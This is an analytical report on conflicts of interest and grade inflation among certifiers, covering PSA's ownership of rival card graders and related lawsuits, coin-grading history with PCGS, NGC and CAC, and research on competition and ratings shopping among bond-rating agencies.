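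On December 15, 2025, Collectors announced that it would buy Beckett, including BGS, its magazines and its price guides (Collectors, 2025). It promised that Beckett would keep its own operations and grading standards, and that the deal would not change prices. Collectors had also said that SGC would operate independently.

After buying Beckett, Collectors had 79 percent of the market by number of cards, and its brands accounted for about 96 percent of spending on graded cards on eBay. Other estimates of its share by volume range from 80 to 83 percent, depending on the period and which small graders they exclude. Beckett added only about three percentage points, but the purchase mattered more because it left CGC as the only large grader outside the group.

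Collectors, the parent company of PSA, also owns PSA's rivals SGC and BGS, which changes PSA's incentives in two opposite ways. PSA could become less careful, because a scandal would cost Collectors less if customers who left PSA went to SGC or BGS. But PSA also has less reason to give lenient grades to a dealer who sends in thousands of cards, because losing that dealer to BGS no longer hurts Collectors much.

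### Favored cards and favored customers

PSA's first certified card is also the best-documented case of special treatment. In 1991 the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and Bruce McNall, a team owner, submitted a Honus Wagner card from the T206 set of about 1910, and PSA gave it an 8. PSA's rules deny a numerical grade to trimmed cards, and Bill Mastro, a dealer, admitted in 2013 that he had trimmed this one. All Vintage Cards' *State Of The Hobby* repeats a 2005 interview in which Bill Hughes, one of the PSA graders, said that PSA knew someone had cut the card and would have labeled it as trimmed if it had been a "disgusting" card. PSA's founder, David Hall, has denied that anyone trimmed it.

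Hughes's account is strong evidence because it goes against his own interest. PSA stood to gain publicity rather than repeat business, since the card later sold for millions and made slabs famous. A certifier still trying to build a reputation may find it harder to turn down a famous client than a large one.

In 2019 collectors on the message board Blowout Forums found cards that had sold in one slab and later appeared in another, apparently altered and with a higher grade. Most were in PSA or BGS slabs, and PWCC, a large eBay seller, had sold many of them. The collectors linked a number of the cards to Gary Moser, whom *The Washington Post* called an alleged card doctor. In one example from the *Post*, which Cohen (2020) retells, a 1952 Stan Musial card with a black print mark sold for $2,800. Seven months later a Musial without the mark sold for $28,100, and collectors believe it was the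 same card. In total, the collectors identified altered cards with sales of $1.4 million.

The FBI asked collectors about Moser, PWCC and PSA's grading practices. Steve Sloan, then PSA's president, blamed "a few dishonest actors" and said the company was investigating. PWCC denied wrongdoing but accepted responsibility for the trimmed cards and said it would stop selling cards from Moser.

The affair shows that PSA missed alterations that amateurs could find, partly by using PSA's own records, but showing that it did so as a favor would take evidence that it treated Moser's cards differently from other people's. Orlando told investors in 2019 that graders often spend about 30 seconds on a card, and a rushed grader will miss a good trim no matter who sends it in. Common ownership may even help catch altered cards, because a card that PSA rejects can turn up next at SGC or BGS. Hoge says that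 PSA and SGC have shared information about counterfeits and suspicious customers, that they have begun to include Beckett, and that the effort has already caught some altered cards.

Eric Savoy, a collector who sued over the altered cards in 2020, also accused PSA of knowingly giving higher grades to preferred customers who sent in many cards. This is the clearest claim that PSA favored repeat customers, but it is only an allegation. Neither the lawsuits nor the press coverage of them includes a controlled study of how PSA treats large submitters. The claim is plausible given what researchers have measured in other markets where the client pays, but card grading has no study comparable to the 2002 experiment.

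### When the grader also trades

Orlando once told Sports Collectors Digest that a grader gives collectors peace of mind because it has "no financial interest in the item itself." That claim is harder to make about Collectors now. It bought Card Ladder, which tracks card prices, in December 2021 and opened a vault for storing cards in July 2022. It also runs a financial services business and helps customers sell their cards through a service that makes offers for cards PSA has just graded.

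These businesses give Collectors another source of income, and they also change its incentives as a grader. A grader that only charges fees may want to please the card's owner with a high grade, but one that also buys the card would prefer a low grade before the purchase and a high one afterward.

In December 2025, some collectors suspected this had happened. A customer had sent PSA a large batch of Pikachu & Zekrom Pokémon cards, and almost all of them were graded 9 or lower. The customer complained in a video and accepted buyback offers for most of the cards. Some of the cards then appeared in PSA's records as 10s, under the same certification numbers. The forum thread *PSA grade changed from 9 to 10 after grading completed* follows the dispute. PSA reportedly called it a "one-off situation" and agreed to make it right.

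The customer later explained that there had been no fraud, which clears PSA of the more serious charge. Someone at PSA had seen the complaint and had the whole order regraded, without knowing that the customer had already accepted the offers. PSA would also have gained very little from cheating on cards worth a few dozen dollars each, and would have been foolish to leave the certification numbers unchanged if it had been cheating.

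Even if the innocent explanation is right, PSA regraded an order for free because its owner had complained to an audience. One forum member who had seen the cards thought many of them deserved a 9 or less. An ordinary customer who disagrees with a grade has to pay for a review. The dispute is therefore fairly good evidence that a customer with a following can get a free review that others can't, though it is poor evidence that PSA manipulates grades for profit.

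Steve Lichtman, a collector of very expensive cards, makes a more serious accusation in a suit filed in July 2026. He alleges that PSA graded some cards too low and refused to "cross" others, which means moving them from competitors' slabs into its own at the same grade. He says PSA did this to protect the value of similar cards owned by Collectors' executives, investors or shareholders. One of these was a 1952 Bowman Mickey Mantle belonging to the chief executive, Nat Turner, who reportedly has between 15,000 and 20,000 PSA-graded cards. Lichtman puts the losses at more than $5 million.

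Collectors told *The Athletic* that the claims are "without merit" and that PSA would "never compromise our grading independence." The company described Lichtman as a customer unhappy that he didn't get the grades he wanted. The case had moved to federal court by the end of July, and Collectors had not yet filed an answer when Morton reported on it in August.

Turner's collection creates a conflict of interest whether or not it ever affected a grade. When only a few copies of a card have a high grade, one more can lower the value of the rest. Yet a strict and honest grader would also turn down many crossovers, and their owners would often find that an insider had a competing card because insiders own so many. PSA's records could help to separate the two explanations. They would support Lichtman if they showed that PSA rejects crossovers of similar quality more often when an insider owns the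 same card.

### The antitrust and consumer suits

Four days after Collectors announced the Beckett deal, Representative Pat Ryan of New York asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In *Congressman Ryan's Letter to FTC Chair on Collecters Consolidation*, he argues that Collectors eliminated its rivals through acquisitions and can now manipulate card values. He warns that Beckett could decline as SGC did, and that new graders will struggle to hire experts when one company employs most of them. He also cites the buyback dispute as a sign of danger, but leaves out the customer's explanation.

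In April 2026 Michael Rasmussen, a collector, filed a proposed class action in California over the purchases of SGC and Beckett by PSA's parent, Collectors Holdings. He seeks remedies including damages and the forced sale of both companies, according to Morton's *PSA Parent Collectors Holdings Faces Antitrust Lawsuit Over SGC, Beckett Acquisitions*. An expanded complaint in August added two plaintiffs and more detail. It alleges that SGC's lowest price rose from $15 to $18 after the purchase, its expedited service went from $40 to $150, and its estimated waits grew to 40 to 50 business days.

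Collectors, PSA's parent company, blames demand. Morton reports in *PSA Parent Collectors Pushes Back On Antitrust Suit Over SGC, Beckett Acquisitions* that in June the company called the suit "long on rhetoric but devoid of substance" and argued that buying small companies to add capacity helps competition. It also argued that nothing prevents CGC from expanding. CGC's chief executive gives this some support in *A Letter from Steven R. Eichenbaum*, where he claims that CGC grew faster than any other grader in 2025 while its waiting times were falling.

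Demand explains PSA's higher prices and longer waits well. Its backlog reached 12.4 million cards in July 2026, even though it had raised capacity by 25 percent in 2025. Demand less easily explains why SGC, which had been fast and cheap, shrank during the same boom. The plaintiffs say that Collectors moved SGC's staff and offices to PSA. If so, PSA could have made up for SGC's lost output, which was about 100,000 cards a month when PSA was grading around 1.6 million, but customers still lost a cheaper and faster alternative.

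The case may not reach that question. On September 21, Collectors again asked Judge John W. Holcomb to send the damages claims to individual arbitration and dismiss the rest, according to *Collectors Seeks Arbitration, Dismissal In Expanded PSA Antitrust Suit* (Morton, 2026). Collectors says all three plaintiffs accepted terms that rule out class actions and did not opt out within the 30 days allowed. Even if the judge agrees, the request to break up the company could stay in court. He had not ruled by late September.

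Nicholas Funk, a collector in Baltimore, is trying to avoid the same obstacle by arguing that customers who used a dealer never accepted PSA's terms. He paid about $300 to have roughly seven cards graded through a dealer. In a 188-page complaint filed in Maryland on July 28, he accuses PSA of fraud under a federal racketeering law. He alleges that PSA sets production quotas, changes its criteria without telling customers, manages the share of cards that get a 10, and profits from its own inconsistency because owners pay again each time they try for a better grade. PSA had not responded to the allegations when WMAR published *Baltimore man sues PSA trading card grading service alleging federal RICO violations*.

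The claim about inconsistency is the easiest to check from outside. PSA earns a fee on every resubmission, and the 2002 estimates and the 189-card test both suggest that another try can pay off. This is far from proof that PSA grades inconsistently on purpose. Evidence of intent would have to come from its quotas, instructions to graders and records of repeat submissions. If the judges send these cases to arbitration, which is usually private, the public may never see those records.

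## Rising grades in rare coins and the market for second opinions

In 1990, decades before collectors began suing PSA, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the coin grader PCGS of falsely claiming that its grades were objective and consistent. PCGS and PSA now have the same parent company. New competitors have entered the market since 1990, including a company that checks other companies' grades, yet many dealers and collectors say that grades have kept rising.

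### From dealers' opinions to sealed grades

Until the mid-1980s, the dealer who sold a coin usually graded it too. *Rare Coin Grading* (Cobin, 2014) describes how a dealer could buy a coin as an MS-65 and then offer it as an MS-66, a difference most people can't see. David Hall, who founded both PCGS and PSA, recalls in PCGS's account of its origins that he appraised hundreds of portfolios of overgraded coins in those years.

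Collectors who wanted an outside opinion could go to ANACS, the certification service of the American Numismatic Association. In 1984 James Halperin and Steve Ivy, who owned the large coin dealer Heritage, started a second service, the Numismatic Certification Institute (NCI). NCI was affiliated with Heritage, though Heritage reportedly did not sell coins that NCI had certified.

Hall and six other dealers put up $100,000 to start PCGS, which opened in February 1986. It sealed each coin in a holder and guaranteed the grade, so that dealers could trade coins without looking at them. The founders expected 3,000 coins a month but received 18,000 in the first month and 35,000 in the second. By August 1987 PCGS had graded 363,560 coins and overtaken both ANACS and NCI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telephone Pitches Tar Reputations of Coin Dealers*. The editor of the weekly *Coin World*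 credited much of this to a network of dealers, which by then had 156 members, who had agreed to sell only PCGS-graded coins and to honor PCGS grades when they bought.

PCGS, a newcomer, displaced the established certifiers in about a year and a half, which no rival has managed against PSA. It had no long record of accuracy, but it could promise owners that dozens of dealers would buy their coins at the printed grade. John Albanese founded its main competitor, NGC, in 1987.

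### The consent decrees

The FTC acted against NCI first. In 1989 NCI and Heritage settled charges that NCI had misled consumers about the value of the coins it certified, and that Heritage had knowingly helped the telemarketer Certified Rare Coin Galleries mislead investors. The FTC's *Annual Report 1989* records that NCI and Heritage agreed to contribute $1.2 million for the telemarketer's customers. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC Issues Rule Against Overgrading* (1989) notes that they did not admit the allegations.

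In *What Forbes Didn't Tell You*, an annotated reply to a 2004 magazine profile, Halperin says that Heritage only sold coins to the telemarketer at wholesale prices and extended it credit. He also says that NCI followed published standards and that PCGS at first applied nearly the same standards more strictly. If so, an MS-65 from NCI was worth less than an MS-65 from PCGS, and a salesman could quote the PCGS price to a buyer who didn't know the difference. A consistent grader can therefore still help mislead people if its grades look the same as a stricter competitor's.

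The PCGS case concerned consistency. The forum thread *Inflated priced pcgs coins/Collectors will be in for a rude awakening?* reproduces the FTC's press release of August 17, 1990, in which the agency charged that PCGS had not provided objective or consistent grading and did not always follow its own "strict anti-self interest policy." Phoebe Morse, an FTC official, said that one coin had gone back to PCGS between four and six times in six weeks and received four different grades, from 62 to 66. PCGS replied that most coins get the same grade when resubmitted. A single point could greatly change a coin's price. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Rare-Coin Business Feels a New Tarnish* (1990), an 1884 silver dollar from the San Francisco mint was trading at $33,500 as an MS-64 and $150,000 as an MS-65.

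PCGS admitted no violation, but it agreed not to misrepresent its grading as objective, consistent or unbiased, and to print a warning about volatile markets in its advertising for two years. The FTC could act only against false or misleading claims and had no power to set a grading standard, so PCGS could grade exactly as before as long as it described its work accurately. The FTC was harder on sellers. Its *Annual Report 1990* lists more than $15 million in judgments for customers of companies accused of misrepresenting the grade or value of rare coins.

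Morse's example is evidence of noise rather than drift, since a standard is unlikely to move four points in six weeks. But noise is enough to raise the grades that buyers see, because the owner can stop resubmitting the coin once it gets the 66.

### Cobin's case for leaving it to the market

Cobin, an economist who favors private alternatives to regulation, considers coin grading the best example yet of a market that regulates itself. A grader earns money only while dealers trust it, and dealers can use prices to compare graders. More than two dozen grading companies had failed by 2013, which suggests that few could win trust, although anyone could enter the business. The companies with the best reputations also charged the most. For standard service on an older gold coin, PCGS charged $45, NGC $30 and a small grader called SEGS $15. Cobin thinks that private certifiers could do similar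 work for buildings, aircraft and medicines.

He measures reputation by what dealers pay for a coin they have not seen, as a percentage of its price in a standard dealers' list. A higher percentage means dealers are more confident that the coin deserves its grade.

| Grader | 1994 | 2013 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCGS | 98 | 83.1 | −14.9 |
| NGC | 89 | 82.9 | −6.1 |
| PCI | 84 | 52.1 | −31.9 |
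| ANACS | 74 | 65.2 | −8.8 |
| INS | 43 | 34.0 | −9.0 |
| NCI | 42 | 42.5 | +0.5 |

The differences between graders support Cobin. In 1994 dealers paid less than half as much for a coin graded by NCI as for one with the same grade from PCGS, so they had recognized that NCI's standard was looser. Dealers also stopped trusting PCI, a smaller grader that changed owners several times in the 2000s, without needing a regulator to tell them to, and it fell from third place to well below ANACS.

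However, Cobin leaves out the FTC's decrees and describes the industry as free of government regulation. Halperin says NCI closed because PCGS and NGC had better products, not because of the FTC, but he is also glad the agency removed some dishonest dealers. Competition was probably the main reason NCI closed, but it didn't help the telemarketer's customers, who had already overpaid.

The changes over time are harder to reconcile with Cobin's account. A PCGS coin with a list price of $1,000 would have sold for $980 sight unseen in 1994 and $831 in 2013. Cobin says that most graders lost some prestige and reads this as a sign of how much the market values good grading. PCGS's standard fee for gold coins tripled over that period, while consumer prices rose by 56 percent. Cobin attributes the rise in fees to better quality, but if quality had improved that much, dealers should have become more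 willing to buy coins sight unseen. He also says that NGC and ANACS improved their positions, but the percentage of list price that their coins brought sight unseen fell for both, and NGC caught up with PCGS only because PCGS's percentage fell further.

The simpler explanation is that dealers came to trust the printed grade less. Suppose half the coins in MS-65 holders are worth the full $1,000 and the other half, which deserve only an MS-64, are worth $660. A dealer who expects to receive an average coin will bid $830, close to the PCGS figure for 2013.

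Other causes could produce the same discount without any change in grading. Owners of the better coins may prefer to show them to buyers in person or resubmit them, leaving the weaker ones for dealers who buy unseen. Cobin also mentions fear of counterfeit slabs. Unseen sales may be a small and unusual part of the trade, since *10 Myths of the Modern Coin Market* gives as its first myth the belief that most certified coins are sold this way. Each percentage is also an average, with a range of about 15 points on either side even for the better graders.

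NCI and INS offer a rough check because both had closed by 2013, so most of the grades on their coins were old. The discount on NCI coins hardly changed, which suggests that the decline at PCGS was at least partly specific to PCGS. But INS coins lost nine points, more than NGC coins did. Cobin's figures are good evidence that dealers trusted printed grades less in 2013 than in 1994, but they provide only weak evidence about the reason.

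### Who gains when grades rise

In a June 1988 magazine advertisement, PCGS said it was building a permanent set of reference coins, which it hoped would be worth $1 million by 1990, and promised that its standards would never change. NGC made a similar claim in the same magazine. *How gradeflation encourages resubmissions* (Bowers, 2016) quotes both advertisements and argues that standards loosened anyway. Q. David Bowers is a coin dealer who published his first catalog in 1955, long before grading companies took over grading, which he prided himself on doing well.

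He reports that in the 1980s an investor paid $100,000 for the only Morgan dollar that a leading service had graded Proof 68. Morgan dollars are silver coins first struck in 1878, and proofs are coins specially made for collectors. By 2016, PCGS and NGC had graded more than 350 Morgan dollars Proof 68 or higher.

Indian Head cents offer less dramatic but more persuasive evidence of rising grades. The published standard for a cent graded Fine 12 requires every letter of LIBERTY to show. Bowers (2016), in *Current State of Certified Grading*, reports that recently certified cents often fall well short of this, while coins certified 25 years earlier generally match the printed standards. Anyone with a magnifying glass can make this comparison, and it does not depend on how many coins people submit. However, Bowers does not say how many cents he examined, and Bill Eckberg, a specialist he quotes,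 suggests that hurried or inconsistent graders could also be responsible.

Bowers thinks grades rise because nearly everyone involved profits. A grader collects five fees on a coin that is submitted five times. One well-known dealer submitted a 1916 dime 24 times. It received an MS-64 the first 23 times and an MS-65 the last time, and the higher grade added many thousands of dollars to its value. Looser standards bring in more business because they give owners a reason to resubmit coins that the company graded correctly years ago. Bowers says most owners of such coins would send them back, and that he would too.

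The owners who lose from rising grades are those who don't resubmit their coins. Reynolds's *How Will Collectors Interpret Certified Coin Grades in the Future?* quotes Kathleen Duncan, a dealer, who says that changes in grading greatly increased the number of certified Walking Liberty half dollars and Washington quarters and drove prices down. The prospect of a similar fall in prices gives PSA a reason not to make its 10s easier to get. Coin graders may have felt this pressure less because their early holders look different from later ones. Cobin reports that dealers regard coins in early holders as more strictly graded and pay extra for them. He offers this as evidence that the market adjusts, but it also means that dealers agree with Bowers about the drift in grading.

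Halperin also agreed, writing that PCGS and NGC had become about as lenient as NCI had been in the 1980s, and in many cases slightly more lenient. This helps to vindicate NCI, but it is unflattering to NGC, of which he then owned nearly 12.5 percent.

That stake also raises the question of whether graders favor some customers. In 2004 Halperin told *Forbes* that Heritage bought thousands of coins each year, removed about 15 percent of them from their holders and resubmitted them, often successfully. He and Ivy together owned close to a quarter of NGC. Halperin replied that their shares carried no votes, that Heritage submitted coins anonymously and that it was treated like any other large submitter. In Numismatic News' *Gradeflation hurts coin collectors*, hobbyist Bruce Frohman says he has heard rumors that graders bend their standards for preferred customers, but he offers no evidence.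 Even with equal treatment, a big dealer that judges coins well gains the most from inconsistent grading, because it can pick out the coins worth resubmitting.

### Why counts cannot prove inflation

The grading companies publish how many coins they have given each grade. The number of high grades would have grown even under a fixed standard, because collectors kept sending in coins that no grader had seen in the 1980s. The increase alone therefore doesn't prove grade inflation, though Bowers uses the 350 Morgan dollars as proof of it.

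Some of the 350 may also be the same coin counted more than once. If an owner cracks a coin out and doesn't return the old label, the company can't know to delete the earlier entry. A coin that moves from PCGS to NGC can appear in both counts. The 1916 dime might appear 24 times, 23 of them as an MS-64, which would make one coin that ended up as an MS-65 look like a large supply of MS-64s. Double counting therefore doesn't always exaggerate the share of high grades.

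The cost of grading affects the counts too. Suppose a coin sells for $20 ungraded or as an MS-64 and for $100 as an MS-65, and grading costs $30. Submitting it is profitable if the chance of an MS-65 is more than 37.5 percent ($30 ÷ $80). If the price of an MS-65 falls to $60, the chance must be more than 75 percent ($30 ÷ $40). Owners will then stop submitting doubtful coins, and the share of MS-65s among new submissions will rise even though grading standards haven't changed.

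The mix of graded coins also changes. By the end of 2013, modern American bullion coins, which investors buy mainly for their metal, made up 30 percent of everything NGC had graded. Most of these coins have never circulated, so they raise the average grade.

Prices are also hard to interpret. Frohman recalls that common Morgan dollars in MS-65 sold for about $300 in the early 1980s and about $150 in 2010, and partly blames looser grading for the fall. The first price dates from an investment boom before PCGS or NGC existed, so the fall can't measure a change in their standards.

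Proving this would require grading the same coins again. Reynolds follows one famous coin, a 1907 twenty-dollar gold piece that PCGS graded 67 before August 1992 and later graded 69. One coin's higher grade might be luck. Rosen's 88 gold pieces, nearly all of which rose in grade, are much better evidence, but he chose coins in holders from a period known for strict grading.

A sounder test would draw 100 coins at random from holders of the late 1980s and another 100 from coins the same company graded last month. The researchers would photograph them all, remove them from their holders and resubmit them under ordinary customers' names. The recent coins would show how much grades change through noise alone. If the old coins rose by an average of 0.8 points and the recent ones by 0.1, the standard would have loosened by about 0.7 points.

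Even this test would probably understate the drift, because owners have already cracked out many of the best coins in old holders. Coins can also deteriorate. Heritage once sold a 1963 cent with a perfect grade of 70 for $39,100, but it later developed a carbon spot and PCGS bought it back. To keep the best coins in the sample, a certifier could set aside a reference collection and have its graders assess it every few years without knowing what it was. PCGS's permanent set would have been ideal for this. An AI evaluator could do the same with a stored copy of an old model, which would not deteriorate, and check whether it now passes a test it used to fail.

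### Paying for a second opinion

Albanese, the founder of NGC, started the Certified Acceptance Corporation (CAC) in 2007 to review coins that PCGS or NGC had already graded. The coin's owner sends it in, still in its holder, and pays a fee. Albanese and another expert decide where the coin falls within its grade. If an MS-65 is in the middle or upper part of the range for that grade, CAC puts a green sticker on the holder. A gold sticker means the coin deserves a higher grade. A coin that barely qualifies for its grade, or doesn't qualify at all, gets no sticker.

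Owners pay CAC to review their coins, so it works under client-pays, as PCGS and NGC do. Unlike them, CAC also buys coins. It posts prices at which it will buy many stickered coins without seeing them, and Albanese says most of its profit comes from trading and stickers alone would have lost money. If CAC approves a weak coin, it may have to buy that coin at the full price, so leniency can cost it money even if nobody exposes the mistake. The posted prices mainly cover common coins, so this protection is weakest for great rarities, where grades matter most. CAC also has an interest in approving the coins it owns, because they are worth more with a sticker.

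Reynolds reports that others have imagined a nonprofit grader whose owners would post prices for every coin it certified. He would include extreme rarities, which would close the gap in CAC's coverage but require very wealthy owners.

CAC is an incomplete check on the graders. Owners choose which coins to send, and a coin without a sticker may have failed CAC's review or never been submitted. CAC's approvals therefore can't show how often PCGS or NGC is wrong. Backchecks of randomly chosen coins could show this if a common pool paid for them. Approval can also be temporary. Reynolds knows two wholesalers who often crack stickered coins out of their holders and resubmit them for a higher grade, at which they may no longer qualify for a sticker.

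Stickered coins sell for more, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the sticker itself. CoinWeek's *Comprehensive Market Study Reveals CAC Price Premiums* compared auction prices with and without stickers, using sales of more than 5,500 coins. CoinWeek commissioned the study, and its author worked independently of CAC but with CAC's cooperation. CAC Grading's *CAC Coins Bring Premiums in April 2026* (2026) lists premiums from 22 to 948 percent, and its *CAC Coins Bring Premiums in June 2026* (2026) lists premiums from 2 to 235 percent. CAC picked these sales to advertise its service, so they are weak evidence of the premium on a typical coin. CAC also approves the better coins, which should sell for more even without a sticker. Comparing two sales of the same coin avoids that problem. In June a rare proof with CAC's grade brought more than $439,000, only 2 percent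 more than it had brought in an earlier holder.

The stickers also complicate Cobin's figures, because CAC opened between his two dates. By 2013 a dealer could reasonably suspect that an unstickered coin had failed CAC's review and offer less for it, even if PCGS and NGC had not changed their standards.

### When the checker became a grader

In October 2022 Albanese announced that CAC would begin grading coins itself. He told Coin World that some customers found it impractical to pay two companies for grading and shipping each way (*CAC Grading Service planned for start in 2023*, 2022). CAC Grading began quietly in June 2023 and had certified nearly 50,000 coins by its full opening that October, according to CoinNews' *CAC Grading Service Goes Live on October 2* (2023). CAC planned to phase out the stickers, but it was still promoting stickered coins in 2026.

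CAC had a way into coin grading that SGC and BGS lacked in cards. It spent 16 years judging coins already graded by the market leaders, PCGS and NGC, and buyers learned to trust its opinion while the coins stayed in their original holders. An owner could try CAC without giving up the resale value of a familiar slab. CAC Grading says the market is now moving from CAC stickers to its own slabs, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

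The change also gave CAC a new conflict of interest. When it only reviewed coins, it gained no grading business by refusing a sticker to a PCGS coin. Now a disappointed owner might move the coin into a CAC holder, so CAC can gain by being too hard on its competitors' grades. CAC also prints its green mark on the labels of its own slabs, so for those coins the same company gives both the first and second opinions.

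### Easy resale and accurate grades

*Justin Hinh on the Business of Coin Grading* (Hinh, 2026) argues that accurate grades hardly matter to the coin trade. Hinh, who works on AI tools for coin collectors, thinks dealers value a slab because they can resell it quickly to other dealers who accept the same labels. A computer might grade more accurately, but dealers won't pay an MS-61 price for a coin that takes twice as long to sell and then brings only the price of an AU-58, a slightly worn coin. He expects the established graders to resist purely technical grading because it would make their grades interchangeable and force them to compete on price. PCGS and its parent have nevertheless filed five patents since 2021 on using AI to identify and grade collectibles.

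The early history of PCGS supports Hinh's argument, since its network of dealers made its coins easy to sell before anyone could know whether its standard would last. The argument also explains how PCGS and NGC could remain the leading grading services while confidence in their grades fell. A dealer who doubts a grade can still trade the coin in its slab, as long as the next dealer applies the same discount.

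Accuracy does matter in this market, though Hinh calls it irrelevant. Dealers cut what they paid for PCI coins, and owners pay CAC to review coins that already have grades. Expert buyers also adjust for individual grades they think are wrong. In January 2012, a 1799 silver dollar with a large fingerprint on the front came to auction in a PCGS holder marked MS-66. Most of the experts Reynolds interviewed thought it deserved an MS-65, and it sold for $260,000, a normal price for that grade. A true MS-66 would probably have brought at least $350,000, so a buyer who relied on the label could have overpaid by $90,000.

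## Bond ratings and vehicle inspections under competition

Bonds and cars offer better evidence about certifiers than coins do, because nothing that happens to a coin after grading can prove that its MS-66 should have been an MS-65. A company with a good credit rating either repays its debts or defaults, and a polluting car that passes its inspection goes on polluting. Economists have used these outcomes, along with millions of individual ratings and test results, to study how competition affects certifiers. They have found more leniency than in the card experiment, though not in every market.

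### Fitch's growth and corporate bonds

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P) runs from AAA down to D, for default. Ratings of BBB− or better count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk." In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or about $212,500 for a $500 million bond, and offered other arrangements to frequent issuers.

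Moody's and S&P dominated the bond rating business for decades. Fitch, founded in 1913, stayed much smaller until new managers recapitalized it in 1989. It then grew, partly by buying other agencies. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's uneven growth across industries to test whether competition affected ratings from Moody's and S&P. Between the first and second halves of the 1995–2006 sample, Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. If competition affected Moody's and S&P, their ratings should have changed more in real estate.

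Ratings rose in industries where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in its share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself and controlled for its finances, the estimate fell to one in nine. The effect was stronger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a better rating. However, average ratings fell slightly over the period, so competition seems only to have made ratings in some industries higher than they would otherwise have been.

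Ratings became less informative as well as higher. Higher ratings alone would do little harm if investors could adjust for them and the ratings still ranked borrowers correctly. Becker and Milbourn looked at about 111,000 bond trades and found that the link between a bond's rating and its yield was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low. Ratings also predicted defaults less well where Fitch's share was higher. A company with a junk rating was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one with an investment-grade rating where Fitch had 13 percent of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had 31 percent.

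Those two multiples are imprecise because the sample contains fewer than 200 defaults, only 40 of them by companies with investment-grade ratings. The evidence on rating levels comes from far more data.

Fitch could also have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway, or where risk was hard to judge. Becker and Milbourn found little sign of either. Fitch's share was unrelated to growth in borrowing or to profits, and accounting figures predicted defaults as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. They also used Fitch's 1995 share to predict its later growth, and again found higher ratings where they expected more competition, though the size of the effect varied too much to be reliable. Unobserved differences between industries remain the main threat to their conclusion, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the result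 to address that problem.

Becker and Milbourn favor a reputational explanation, in which an agency stays accurate to protect its future profits and a new rival reduces the profits it can expect. In the inequality q × L > G, competition lowers L, the loss from exposure. Grade shopping is a less likely explanation here because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer can add a rating from Fitch but can't avoid the other two.

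### How shopping biases honest ratings

Issuers of structured debt have more control over which ratings are published. A bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The senior tranches get paid first and usually carry AAA ratings, while the junior ones absorb the first losses. An agency can't rate the deal without the bank's data on the loans, so the bank can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding that data. The agency also typically earns its full fee only if its rating is published. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, by Skreta and Veldkamp, shows that letting issuers choose which ratings to publish can bias the published ratings even if every agency is honest.

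Suppose that of 1,000 bonds, 500 are safe and 500 are risky. An agency rates each bond either top or low and is right 80 percent of the time. With one agency, 400 safe bonds and 100 risky ones receive the top rating. Half of all bonds are safe and half get the top rating, so the agency has no bias.

Now a second agency enters the market. It is as accurate as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first agency's. Each issuer asks both agencies for a rating and publishes the better one. A risky bond gets two low ratings only 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 180 of the 500 risky bonds now reach investors with a top rating. So do 480 of the safe ones. About two-thirds of the bonds carry a top rating, although neither agency has relaxed its standard.

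| What investors see | Safe bonds | Risky bonds | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top rating from the only agency | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| A top rating, the better of two | 480 | 180 | 27% |
| Top ratings from both agencies | 320 | 20 | 6% |

If issuers have to publish both ratings, as in the last row, investors can pick out 340 bonds that both agencies rated highly, only 20 of which are risky. Another 320 bonds have one high rating and one low one, which gives investors reason to be cautious. Adding a second agency therefore makes ratings more informative if investors see both, but less reliable if issuers choose which to publish. A third agency would raise the risky share to 33 percent if issuers published only the best rating.

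Ratings shopping has little effect when agencies usually agree. If both were right 99 percent of the time, the second agency would raise the number of risky bonds with a top rating only from 5 to about 10. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the financial crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but shopping became worthwhile only once securities grew complex enough for honest analysts to disagree. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but the market for ratings could then collapse if investors free ride on ratings that others paid for.

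*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) adds investors who take ratings at face value. Suppose a safe bond is worth $100 and a risky one $60. If these investors think that 20 percent of top-rated bonds are risky, they will pay $92, but when issuers shop between two agencies, the average top-rated bond is worth only about $89. An investor who understands the system will pay $89 but will still know less about each bond than if both ratings were public.

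In Bolton and colleagues' model, two agencies can produce a worse outcome than a monopoly even if competition doesn't make either one more lenient. They also predict that agencies will understate risk more in booms than in recessions. They propose that issuers pay before they learn the rating, and that every rating an agency produces become public. Issuers could still get a second rating, but they couldn't hide the first.

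### Better ratings for bigger clients

Ratings shopping can happen even when agencies are honest, but agencies may also favor clients who bring them a lot of work. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) tested this on 672 deals from 1999 to 2011. Most deals had ratings from more than one of the three big agencies, so the sample contained 1,404 deal-agency pairs.

Each agency's ratings for a deal were combined into one score, with lower scores meaning better ratings. The score averages the estimated extra interest investors demanded at each rating level compared with a AAA tranche, weighted by tranche size. Compared with a AAA tranche, a BBB tranche paid about 0.78 percentage points more and a junk tranche about 2.61 more. A deal with 90 percent of its value in AAA, 8 percent in BBB and 2 percent in junk would score about 0.11 percentage points, close to the average of 0.10.

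Efing and Hau measured how valuable a client was to an agency by adding up the securities that the agency rated for that issuer in the twelve months around the deal. Big issuers might deserve better ratings because they are more skilled or more creditworthy, so they compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76 percent more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave both agencies the same amount. Efing and Hau also controlled for late payments on the underlying loans and for several protections against losses.

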